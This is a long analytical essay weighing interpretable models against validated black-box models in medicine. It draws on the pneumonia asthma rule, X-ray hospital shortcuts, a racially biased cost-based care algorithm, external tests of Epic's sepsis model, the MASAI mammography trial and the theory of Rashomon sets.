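If all four premises are true, a hospital can find and remove a dangerous pattern before it harms anyone. The argument depends on all of them, because an error that gets past any step can reach patients. Its standard example, a 1990s pneumonia study, supports the first two premises much better than the last two.

### Pneumonia and the asthma rule

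Most Americans with pneumonia recover at home, where care is cheaper and usually more comfortable, but some would die without hospital treatment. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight ways of building a model to help doctors tell the two groups apart, using the records of 14,199 patients at 78 American hospitals. Each program trained on 9,847 patients and predicted which of the other 4,352 would die. It could use 46 facts from the patient's admission, including age, temperature and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died.

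The eight models performed about equally well. Among the 30% of patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died, whichever model did the rating. The differences were larger on a second set of 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used it to predict death within 30 days, severe complications or emergency intensive care. The first set of patients served again when Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tried newer methods on it. The main AUCs were:

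| Model | Death, 14,199 patients | Any dire outcome, 2,287 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| Rule learner | – | 0.851 |
| Neural network | – | 0.863 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.846 | – |
| Generalised additive model with pairs | 0.858 | – |

Caruana and colleagues describe the gap between the network's AUC of 0.863 and logistic regression's 0.774 as wide, but it probably exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. Logistic regression reached 0.828 when trained on 1,200 of the patients and fell to 0.774 only when trained on all 1,601, perhaps because of how the program chose its variables. The rule learner's AUC was not significantly lower than the network's.

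Caruana, who worked on the project, recalls that the rule learner produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. According to Caruana and colleagues, the logistic regression also had this pattern, as a negative weight, and the researchers only inferred that the neural network must have learned it too. Retellings often get this wrong. Padmanabhan and colleagues, for example, attribute the pattern to a black box. The account also depends on Caruana's later writing. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner and lists asthma among its inputs, but neither that paper nor the 1997 comparison prints the rule.

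In the 1997 comparison, versions of the rule learner had between 90 and 427 rules, which voted on each patient with different strengths. Few people would work through all the rules and votes by hand, but anyone could read a single rule and notice if it was surprising.

### Why the tests missed it

The project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real, for reasons given in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017). People with asthma watch their breathing, so they seek help early. Doctors treat them as high-risk and may send them straight to intensive care. They could therefore die less often than other pneumonia patients, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. This explanation is plausible, but the 2015 paper gives no figures to confirm it. If it is correct, the rule was dangerous, because the model was meant to decide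 who would get hospital care, and asthmatics had a low risk only if they received that care.

Testing on patients held back from training could not reveal the problem, because those patients came from the same hospitals and had the same care. A model that rated asthmatics as safe therefore scored better. The researchers knew about this weakness in general terms. Both Ambrosino and colleagues and the 1997 comparison state the assumption that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The asthma rule identified a specific group for whom that assumption was probably false.

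In the 2005 results, the neural network would have sent 394 of 686 test patients home at one cut-off, and five of them (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had sent 280 home, and five of those (1.8%) had one. The network therefore seemed able to keep more people out of hospital at no extra risk. But 132 of its 394 patients had been treated in hospital, and its figure would still have been 1.3% if that treatment had prevented dire outcomes in 20 of them.

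The researchers could have repaired the network's treatment of asthma, for instance by retraining it without asthmatic patients. But Caruana and colleagues explain that they worried it might contain similar patterns nobody had thought of. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, may also get aggressive treatment, so a network could have learned that pregnancy is protective. They decided against using the network on patients and used logistic regression instead, since they could change its asthma weight by hand. The 2005 paper still presented the network as the best model and estimated that it might save the United States almost $1.5 billion a year, subject to further study, so they evidently hadn't given up on developing it.

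The 2015 paper doesn't identify the logistic regression that went into use. A likely candidate is the Pneumonia Severity Index, a scoring system described in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997). Fine and colleagues derived it from 14,199 inpatients, the same number as in the comparison, and Fine was also an author of both of Cooper's papers. Guideline Central's *PSI/PORT Score*, an online version of the index, doesn't include asthma, so asthma doesn't affect a patient's score. It is unclear whether the asthma rule had anything to do with that.

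### An X-ray model that used the hospital as a clue

The evidence for shortcuts in chest X-ray models is more direct, because researchers could create a shortcut on purpose. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Of these images, 34% from Mount Sinai and 1.2% from the NIH had a pneumonia label. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana, which had supplied no training data.

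Much of the first figure came from the network telling the hospitals apart. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using anything in the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. Within a single hospital, where that ranking cannot help, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Padmanabhan and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that the network relied on hospital artefacts "rather than actual pathology", since a network that detected no pathology should have scored about 0.5 within each hospital.

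Zech and colleagues then trained a second network just to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from the two training hospitals. Metal markers that technicians place beside the patient gave strong clues, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. To find out whether a pneumonia model would exploit such clues, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of the patients in every set had pneumonia, but the split between the hospitals varied:

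| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of whether a patient had pneumonia, the network did better at the hospitals it was trained on and tended to do worse in Indiana. The improvement at the training hospitals is large and clear, but the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

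External validation exposed this shortcut, but it would miss some others. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to look for the tube. The network would pass tests at any hospital that treats collapsed lungs in the usual way, but fail in the emergency department, where patients don't have their tubes yet. The asthma rule is the same kind of shortcut, because it will fit the records of any hospital where doctors give asthmatics early and intensive care.

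### What a readable model reveals

An interpretable model can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut involves a named variable, such as the asthma column in the pneumonia data. The X-ray network had no column for the hospital and identified the hospital from unnamed patterns of pixels. The second premise therefore applies mainly to models of tabular records, for which the evidence is good.

The generalised additive model that Caruana and colleagues trained in 2015 had 46 curves and ten surfaces for pairs of inputs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care. Caruana believes that the old neural network had also learned the chest pain effect, although the rule learner had produced no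 rule for it. Reading a simple model is therefore an unreliable way to find out what a more complex one has learned from the same data.

Researchers could have tested the neural network for the asthma pattern by running altered records through it. The curves are more useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to look for. The heart-rate curve, for example, had an odd flat stretch in the middle. Researchers investigated and found no patient with a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because the database had stored both normal and missing values as zero. The 1997 comparison, which Caruana co-wrote, had mentioned this in a note under a table, yet the 2015 paper describes it as surprising.

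Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, they displayed only the six terms that raised the risk most. Lists like this are convenient for a doctor with one patient, but they would have hidden the asthma problem. Asthma lowered the predicted risk, so it would have ranked near the bottom for an asthmatic patient.

### A formula that predicted cost instead of need

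Some faults lie outside the formula. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that selects patients for care management, which provides extra nursing and appointments for people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million Americans a year. At the hospital they studied, patients scoring in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

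The researchers compared 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black with 43,539 who described themselves as White. They had each patient's score and data on the patient's later health from diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score (4.8 compared with 3.8). If equally ill patients had had equal access, Black patients' share of those above the cut-off would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

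The algorithm didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, so accurate cost predictions underestimated their need. When the researchers trained their own models on the same data, Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group if the target was cost and 27% if it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on 3.7 million patients, and a revised target that combined cost with health reduced it by 84%.

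Reading the formula alone would not have revealed this. Suppose a readable version of the score added $1,500 for each chronic condition to half of last year's spending. Two patients each have four conditions, but one spent $12,000 last year and the other $7,000, so their scores are $12,000 and $9,500. A careful reader might ask why equally ill people get different scores, but past spending is a sensible predictor of future spending, and nothing in the formula indicates that the second patient is more likely to be Black. To find the bias, the reader would have to know that the score was used to measure need and that Black patients spend less than other patients who are equally ill.

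Both facts can be learned without an interpretable model. The company can disclose the first by stating the target. The second came from comparing scores with patients' health, which works just as well on a black box. An interpretable model trained on the same target would have had much the same bias, and its sensible-looking weights might even have reassured people. This doesn't refute the second premise, which is about shortcuts, but it means a hospital could follow every step of a model's calculation and still overlook a serious fault.

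### Whether reviewers recognise an error

The asthma rule was an easy error to catch because, as Caruana remarks, nobody needs medical training to find it suspicious. An error that fits what a reviewer already expects is much harder to notice, and showing people more of a model may not help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked members of the public to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple linear model. Compared with participants who saw only the model's predictions, those who also saw its weights were better at anticipating what it would predict but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to take in. Pricing apartments is very different from practicing medicine, and a doctor who reviews a model at leisure is in a better position than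 someone judging one case after another. Still, the experiment weakens the assumption that people will notice a model's errors once they can see how it works.

Caruana and colleagues didn't test whether doctors who had never heard the asthma story would have picked out that curve from the other 55 terms. They also couldn't confidently explain some features of their own curves. In the pneumonia model, risk jumped at about age 67 and again at 86, and fell after 100. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be noise. They suggest that the fall after 100 was probably noise too, but that it might be real, since a few people have genes that help them reach a great age. In a 2022 talk, Caruana presented the fall as a problem to fix by not allowing risk to decrease with age. That is a reasonable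 choice, but it is based on a belief about very old people rather than on anything in the curve.

Experts can also reject a pattern that is surprising but true. In the readmission model, patients with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year had a lower risk of returning as inpatients. This looks like a mistake to anyone who doesn't know that many of them come in once or twice a week for dialysis and so get regular care. Sometimes the whole profession is wrong, as when doctors long avoided giving beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, to patients with heart failure because they expected the drugs to make it worse. In 1999 two large trials, CIBIS-II and MERIT-HF, found that beta-blockers cut deaths in such patients by about a third. A cardiologist in 1990 who saw a model in which the drugs lowered the risk might well have treated this as an error and changed the model.

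Whether a pattern is an error can also depend on what the model is for. Caruana points out that the asthma rule would be right for an insurer forecasting deaths and costs under normal care, but wrong for a hospital using the prediction to decide on that care. Even with the full formula, a reviewer needs to know how the hospital will use the model to judge whether the asthma term should stay.

### Whether the correction is safe

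In a logistic regression, removing the asthma rule takes a few seconds. Caruana and colleagues say that the weight on asthma can be changed from negative to positive, or set to zero. A zero weight treats asthma as irrelevant, although the doctors considered it a serious danger. A positive weight requires choosing a size, and the right size depends on how many asthmatics would die at home, which the hospital records can't show.

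Related inputs complicate the edit further. Besides asthma, the pneumonia data recorded chronic lung disease and wheezing, which often occur in the same patients. If, for example, asthma contributes −0.3 to a patient's log-odds, chronic lung disease −0.2 and wheezing −0.1, the three terms together lower the patient's risk from the average of 11% to 6.4%. Setting the asthma term to zero raises it only to 8.4%, which is still below average for a patient who should be well above it. In the actual data, asthma was also one of ten diseases counted in another of the 46 inputs, so a reviewer who looked only at the asthma curve would have missed part of asthma's effect on the prediction.

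Deleting the asthma column and retraining the model may be worse, because the program would then shift part of the asthma effect to wheezing, lung disease and other conditions that often accompany asthma, where it would be harder to find. Caruana therefore advises keeping such variables in the data and editing the finished model, and gives the same advice for race and sex. This seems right for the pneumonia model, as long as the reviewer checks the predictions for whole patients and not just one curve.

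An edit of this kind also depends on a claim about cause and effect, which the model doesn't contain. Caruana and colleagues warn that people are tempted to treat readable curves as causal. In their readmission model, high doses of prednisone and several cancer drugs were associated with a high risk of readmission. This was probably because the patients taking them were very ill, so a doctor who withheld the drugs to lower the predicted risk would do harm. A reviewer who set those terms to zero because the drugs are supposed to help would also make the model worse, since it would then underestimate the risk of some of the sickest patients. Both the asthma term and the prednisone term were side effects of how doctors treat patients, but only the asthma term needed correcting, because the two models were meant to inform different decisions.

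The original data can't show whether an edit was right. Suppose that 6% of asthmatics die in hospital but 20% would die at home. On hospital records, a model that puts their risk at 6% is perfectly calibrated, and one that a doctor has corrected to 20% looks badly wrong. The 2015 paper reports no test of an edited model. Hsiao and colleagues' earthquake model lost some accuracy when they redrew its curves. The edits may have removed a pattern peculiar to that earthquake or something true, and more data from the same earthquake would not show which.

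Better evidence would have to come from outside the existing data. The 1997 comparison notes that sending patients home at random would be unethical because some would be too ill. It proposes instead giving the model to randomly selected doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. The 2005 paper cites a similar controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which access to a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. Such a trial can show whether a corrected model is safe to use, and it would work equally well for a model that nobody can interpret.

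## The opposing view that testing matters more than tracing

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that regulators might do better to demand trials instead of asking how a model works, if a trial can show that the model is safe whether or not anyone can follow its calculation. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached similar conclusions about post hoc explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), as did Babic, Gerke and colleagues in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021).

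Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Theories about why a treatment should work have a worse record. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, believing this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent it. Researchers stopped the trial early because more of them were getting lung cancer and dying than in the comparison group. London adds that doctors' own judgements are often opaque, even to colleagues. He concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models, without evidence that patients gain something in return for any lost accuracy, is "a lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley,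 Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes the phrase to dispute it.

An explanation doesn't show that a prediction is right. A nurse who reads "+4 for blood pressure" learns at best what changed the predicted risk, and a wrong prediction comes with the same kind of breakdown as a correct one. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding", because users think they understand the black box when they have seen only an imitation of it. They also warn that changing a few pixels of an image can produce a very different explanation. Ghassemi and colleagues think current methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients.

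Regulators should therefore ask for tests. Ghassemi and colleagues want rigorous validation on the developers' own patients and elsewhere. Babic and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let most AI devices onto the market because they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. They want well-designed trials at least for the riskier devices. London would restrict each model to the tasks it has performed accurately in tests, much as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats.

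Of the three papers, only London's argues directly against preferring interpretable models, and his argument holds only where those models are less accurate. Babic and colleagues say that interpretable models are not their main target, so someone could accept nearly everything they say and still agree with Rudin that hospitals should avoid black boxes.

### How far a model resembles a drug

Few doctors have read the trials behind the drugs they prescribe. They trust a drug because the FDA approved it and other experts use it, and Babic and colleagues think they could trust a medical AI in the same way. This is a good argument against banning black boxes altogether, as Hatherley and colleagues accept, but it helps less in choosing between a black box and an interpretable model. Nobody could have chosen a version of aspirin with a known mechanism, but developers of a risk score can often choose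 a model that people can follow.

The comparison with drugs also fails when a model moves to a new hospital. A lithium tablet contains the same substance everywhere, but a model's inputs depend on how each hospital treats its patients and keeps its records. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the threshold score needed to detect 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

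Models can also change after approval. Hospitals can retrain the second version of Epic's sepsis model on their own records, and all four hospital systems in the study had done so. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, so dozens of different models may share its name, and a trial of one is only indirect evidence about the others.

The biggest difference is that drug trials measure what happens to patients, while most tests of models measure whether the predictions came true. Accurate predictions may not improve decisions. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests, and the Copenhagen software that listens for cardiac arrest in emergency calls did better on recorded calls. But in a randomised trial, Amann and colleagues report, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cases than dispatchers who didn't. London allows for this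 by proposing trials that compare a model with usual care on outcomes that matter to patients, followed by regular audits. Very few models in use have met that standard.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Epic built it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Its inputs include demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures. It calculates a new score for each patient every 15 minutes.

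Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They used a threshold of 6, which was within the range that Epic recommended:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

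Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. Staff who responded only to a patient's first alert would have to assess eight patients to find one case. They would have to assess 109 to find one that would begin within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

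Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital needs to set its own. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on it. Epic's better point was that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time. That is a benefit, though staff would have had to deal with alerts in about 38 hospital stays for each of those patients.

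Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own tests. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap to how Epic defined the outcome its model was trained to predict. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on this definition learns to predict which cases of sepsis doctors will recognise and when. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

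The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later analysis of the model's scores for 77,000 adults in hospital. The AUC was 0.87 over the whole stay, but it fell to 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than chance, using only scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that some of the model's inputs, including antibiotics, reflected doctors' suspicions. A patient's score could therefore rise because a doctor had already begun treating the infection. This is a shortcut, since hospitals bought the model to warn doctors who had not yet noticed anything.

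Results elsewhere were often no better. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments in Houston, with a median warning time of zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

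### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which adds up the outputs of a long series of boosted decision trees. Nobody could work through the sum by hand. Epic also replaced the billing codes with a clinical definition of sepsis.

Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across health systems, and the second's from 0.82 to 0.92. The second was better at every site and every threshold. It kept most of its advantage, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis).

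Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version at nine Massachusetts hospitals without showing clinicians the scores, so the scores couldn't affect treatment. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. Easy cases substantially raised the 0.89, which was for the definition used in training. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and only 374 of those 135,163 patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom the prediction is harder and matters more, the AUC was 0.75.

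False alarms are still common. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 21% of encounters and caught 82% of sepsis cases, but only 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) counted every alert separately and found about 24 false alerts for each true one.

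No one has convincingly shown that Epic's sepsis model helps patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests an improvement, which compared one health system before and after it introduced the model's alerts. The odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, so if the alerts led staff to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients would have fallen even if treatment had not improved.

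### Complexity, secrecy or missing tests

The first version of Epic's model was a logistic regression, so its problems didn't come from complexity. The replacement is much harder to follow and predicts better, but this doesn't prove that complexity helped, because Epic also changed the target and introduced local training.

It is harder to judge how much secrecy mattered. Epic said that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model, which seems to mean that it disclosed the details to the hospitals that bought it. Doctors elsewhere couldn't look up the weights. If Epic had published them, someone might well have asked why a course of antibiotics should count as an early sign of sepsis, and the answer would have exposed the shortcut without any patient data. This supports tracing. But if Epic's statement is accurate, hundreds of hospitals had the information and installed the model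 anyway. The Michigan researchers needed only the scores and the patients' records to show that it performed badly.

The lack of independent testing seems most to blame. The Michigan study appeared three years after the model's release, when hundreds of hospitals were already using the model. Epic did test its model, at three sites, and got respectable results, so a rule that only said "test before use" would not have prevented this. A useful test had to count only predictions made before doctors acted, and the people designing it had to know how Epic had defined sepsis and that antibiotics were an input. Good validation therefore depends on disclosure, although it doesn't require an interpretable model.

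### A black box with a randomised trial behind it

The strongest support for putting validation first comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening supported by Transpara, commercial software that uses neural networks to look for cancer. The software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read most of the examinations, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could see the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas.

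The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This is a better test than counting the cancers found at screening, since some of those would never have caused harm. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. This met the trial's aim of showing that AI support was not meaningfully worse than double reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Earlier results, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), showed that with AI support radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers.

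Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI Reduced Interval Cancers by 12% in Landmark Trial* takes its headline from the software's manufacturer and goes further than the evidence. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI-supported screening and 93 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sensitivity did rise significantly, from 73.8% to about 80.5%. But AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers, while the number of interval cancers was only about 11 lower. The next round of screening would probably have found some of the rest, and finding them sooner is useful if earlier treatment helps. Others may have been growing so slowly that the women would never have known about them, and finding those raises sensitivity without benefiting anyone. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

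Even with these reservations, the evidence is far stronger than anything published about Epic's model, and nobody had to follow the network's calculation to obtain it. But the trial tested radiologists working with the software, not the software alone. A radiologist can look at the spot marked on a mammogram and disagree, while a nurse who sees a sepsis score of 37 has nothing similar to check.

### What tests leave out

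Trials like MASAI are rare, partly because they are slow. Interval cancers can take two years to appear, and the final results came out in 2026, about three years after the first results. A company may release several new versions of its model in that time. If regulators required a trial of this size for every model and update, hospitals would have few models to use. But accepting less evidence would weaken the comparison with drugs.

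A test also covers only the patients in it. Dutta and colleagues had nearly 200,000 encounters, but only one of the 1,397 patients admitted from obstetrics met the definition of sepsis they used for training. Their AUC of 0.80 for this group describes how that one patient ranked against the others. Pregnancy changes normal heart rate and blood counts, so an obstetrician who could read the model might notice if it treated healthy values as warning signs. For groups this small, reading the model may be the only check available before hospitals use it, although it depends on the reader recognising the error. Under London's rule, hospitals would withhold the model from obstetric patients until someone had tested it on them, which is safe but could leave them without a model for years.

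Performance can also drift as patients or treatments change. Dutta and colleagues saw no drift over about five months, but a model in use is harder to monitor than one running silently. Wong and colleagues explain that an alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis. The patient may then count as a correct prediction because of the alert, making the model appear more accurate than it is. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small at their sites, but they know of no standard solution. An interpretable model would have the same problem, but when its performance falls, staff can see which inputs matter and look for a change in how the hospital records them.

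The asthma rule in the pneumonia model also passed ordinary tests. London replies that nobody should use a model for a decision it hasn't been tested on. He is right, but the only direct test of that decision would have been to send some asthmatic patients home.

Each side concedes a good deal to the other. Babic and colleagues accept that explanations can help researchers improve a model, and that simple models may do as well as complex ones when the data consist of a few meaningful facts about each patient. When a hospital rations treatment, for example by using predicted kidney damage to allocate scarce dialysis machines, they would want an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients are entitled to know the rules in advance. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanations but accept many of the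 criticisms.

Hatherley and colleagues agree that post hoc explanations don't solve the problem and that accuracy matters. But they argue that a less accurate model may still do patients more good if doctors understand it and therefore use it well. They add that developers have a reason to build interpretable models even if doctors' preference for them is only a prejudice, because a model that doctors ignore helps nobody. The Copenhagen trial fits this account, but it didn't include a version of the software that dispatchers could understand, so it would take another trial to find out whether they would have acted on more of the alerts.

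## Do interpretable models predict as well as black boxes?

Restricting developers to interpretable models, which a person can follow, does not always reduce accuracy. Whether it usually does, given the data, time and skill that developers have, depends on the kind of data. For tables of patient records, the loss is often very small.

Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best interpretable model cannot fit the training data better than the best model overall. But it can fit equally well, and it may predict better for new patients, because a more flexible model can also learn chance patterns in the training data that won't recur.

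Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests, wrote in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that Breiman had a narrow idea of a simple model, limited to linear formulas and the decision trees grown by CART, his 1984 program, which never searches for the best tree as a whole. A linear formula changes the total by the same amount for every year of age, and Rudin knows of no health-care model for which that is appropriate. She argues that most of the conflict between simplicity and accuracy disappears once simple models include curves and properly optimised trees.

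*Open your black box classifier* (Lisboa, 2023) reports that an interpretable model can represent any black box that predicts probabilities from tabular data without losing performance, but a model short enough to follow can't always do this. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when outcomes depend mainly on many inputs acting together. Suppose a drug harms only patients who have weak kidneys, take a second drug and carry a certain gene. A generalised additive model that includes only the effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs cannot reproduce that pattern exactly. One extra rule would fix this, but a black box may rely on hundreds of such combinations, and nobody could follow a model that listed them all.

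### The Rashomon set

Breiman also noticed that very different models often predict about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the idea into a definition. The Rashomon set contains every model f for which

error(f) ≤ error(best) + θ

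The "best" model is the most accurate one of the kind being considered, and θ is a small margin that the developer chooses. If the best model is wrong for 20% of patients and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong for at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of all the models considered that are in the set.

The larger the share of models in the set, the better the chance that at least one of them is simple. Suppose a developer is considering 100,000 models and 1% of them are in the set. The 2019 paper calculates that if the simple models were drawn at random, 526 of them would be enough for a 99% chance that at least one is about as good as the best model. If only 0.1% were in the set, it would take 5,156. Simple models are not a random draw, so the paper also proves a result that doesn't assume they are. That result requires that every good complex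 model has a simple one close to it, and that models close to each other have similar errors.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why the set is often large for data about people. Noise means randomness in the outcome. Two patients with identical records may fare differently because of genes, diet or luck that the records don't contain. One way noise can help simple models is by narrowing the gap between their error rates and those of complex models. Suppose a complex model is wrong for 5% of patients and a simple one for 8%, and chance then reverses one outcome in five. The error rates become 23% and 24.8%. The gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1.8, so the simple model is now in the set if the margin is two points.

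The 2023 paper describes a longer route, which includes the developer's own choices:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample of patients to the next.
2. Complex models therefore do noticeably worse on new patients than on the training data.
3. Developers who test on held-out patients see this and switch to a simpler kind of model.
4. Among simpler kinds of model, a larger share are nearly as good as the best, so an even simpler one may do.

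The researchers proved parts of this under stated assumptions and tested the rest. When they added noise to real data sets, the best decision trees became shallower. In 19 data sets, the share of models that were good shrank as the researchers allowed more complex models.

Rudin saw this pattern before she had a theory to explain it. From 2007 she worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using dispatchers' notes and cable records dating back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods predicted no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could understand the logistic regression model, and their comments helped her team find faults in the data, which improved the predictions.

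### What a large set doesn't guarantee

A developer cannot check the theory's main assumption for a particular hospital, because the theory concerns errors on all future patients, which nobody can measure. If the set is small, the theory gives no guarantee. Semenova and Chen also concede that the link between noise and a large set is supported mostly by experiments.

Even if a good simple model exists, finding it may take an impractical amount of computing. In the theorems, "simple" means only that a model comes from a smaller or less flexible family, so a linear formula with 200 inputs can qualify.

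Two models in the same set can make very different predictions for individual patients. If each is wrong for 20% of patients, they could disagree about as many as 40%. A hospital that replaces a black box with an equally accurate score may therefore keep the same average accuracy but change which patients get help. It needs to compare the two models' errors for groups such as the very old. Even a difference of one percentage point in accuracy means ten extra mistakes per 1,000 patients.

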